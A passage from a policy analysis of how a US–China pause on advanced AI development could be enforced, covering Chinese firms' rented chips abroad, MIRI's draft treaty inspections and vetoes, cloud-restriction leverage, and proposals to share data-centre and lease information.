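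MIRI's draft covers research that crosses several borders. It gives the example of a company in one country employing someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and it makes all three governments responsible. ByteDance nearly fits this example, with its headquarters in Beijing, researchers in Singapore and rented chips in Malaysia.

If a host state stayed outside the treaty and allowed banned work, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, seize chips, sabotage systems or attack a data centre. Threatening Malaysia with force over a lease would be a poor way to get quick cooperation. Baker and colleagues prefer to use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries from the start, which would also reduce the number of governments that have to agree. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a pause unworkable from the first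 day, so spreading chips over many host states could make a pause much harder to sustain if each state needs its own inspectors.

### Washington's leverage and the move home

In a joint halt, Washington's influence over Oracle and over operators that depend on Nvidia would let it stop much of the compute that Beijing couldn't. A Chinese-only halt is more awkward, because Beijing would have to ask its main rival to stop any chips that Chinese companies couldn't stop themselves. Washington would probably agree, since it would lose little more than Oracle's rent. Beijing might not want to ask, because it would have to reveal its companies' leases, and Washington might refuse to let those companies return to the leased compute when the halt ended. If Beijing didn't ask, other governments would see that the halt relied on Chinese companies' obedience for more than a quarter of those companies'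 compute.

Washington may soon have less of this leverage. Tan argued in May 2026 that the United States could use cloud restrictions only once, and that using them early would give up influence it might need later. Washington has begun to use them with the November licence rule. If Chinese tenants leave by February, few rentals will be left to suspend in an emergency. Tan also warned that China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. A US order to cut off Chinese tenants without Beijing's agreement could therefore damage the cooperation that a joint halt needs.

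Moving Chinese computing home makes a halt easier for Beijing to enforce, but Washington loses the foreign operators who could confirm it and would have to rely on inspectors instead. MIRI's draft would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and would allow up to 20 such challenge inspections a year in each country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Even without vetoes, 20 inspections a year would be far too few if smuggled chips were spread over 190 to 1,550 sites, the range implied by the order sizes dealers described.

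Scher and colleagues also mention the opposite approach, in which countries would place important AI hardware in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The United States and China could also install switches that let them permanently disable each other's clusters. Rented chips in Malaysia already provide a little of this assurance by accident, because Beijing can't keep them running if Malaysia and the operator want them off. Neither government seems likely to accept such an arrangement for its most important clusters, and Chinese companies are moving away from it.

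*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start more modestly, by sharing the locations of their major AI data centres. The United States and China could also share information about leases. American operators would report their Chinese tenants, Chinese companies would report the chips they rent, and the two governments could investigate any mismatch before they needed to order a halt.
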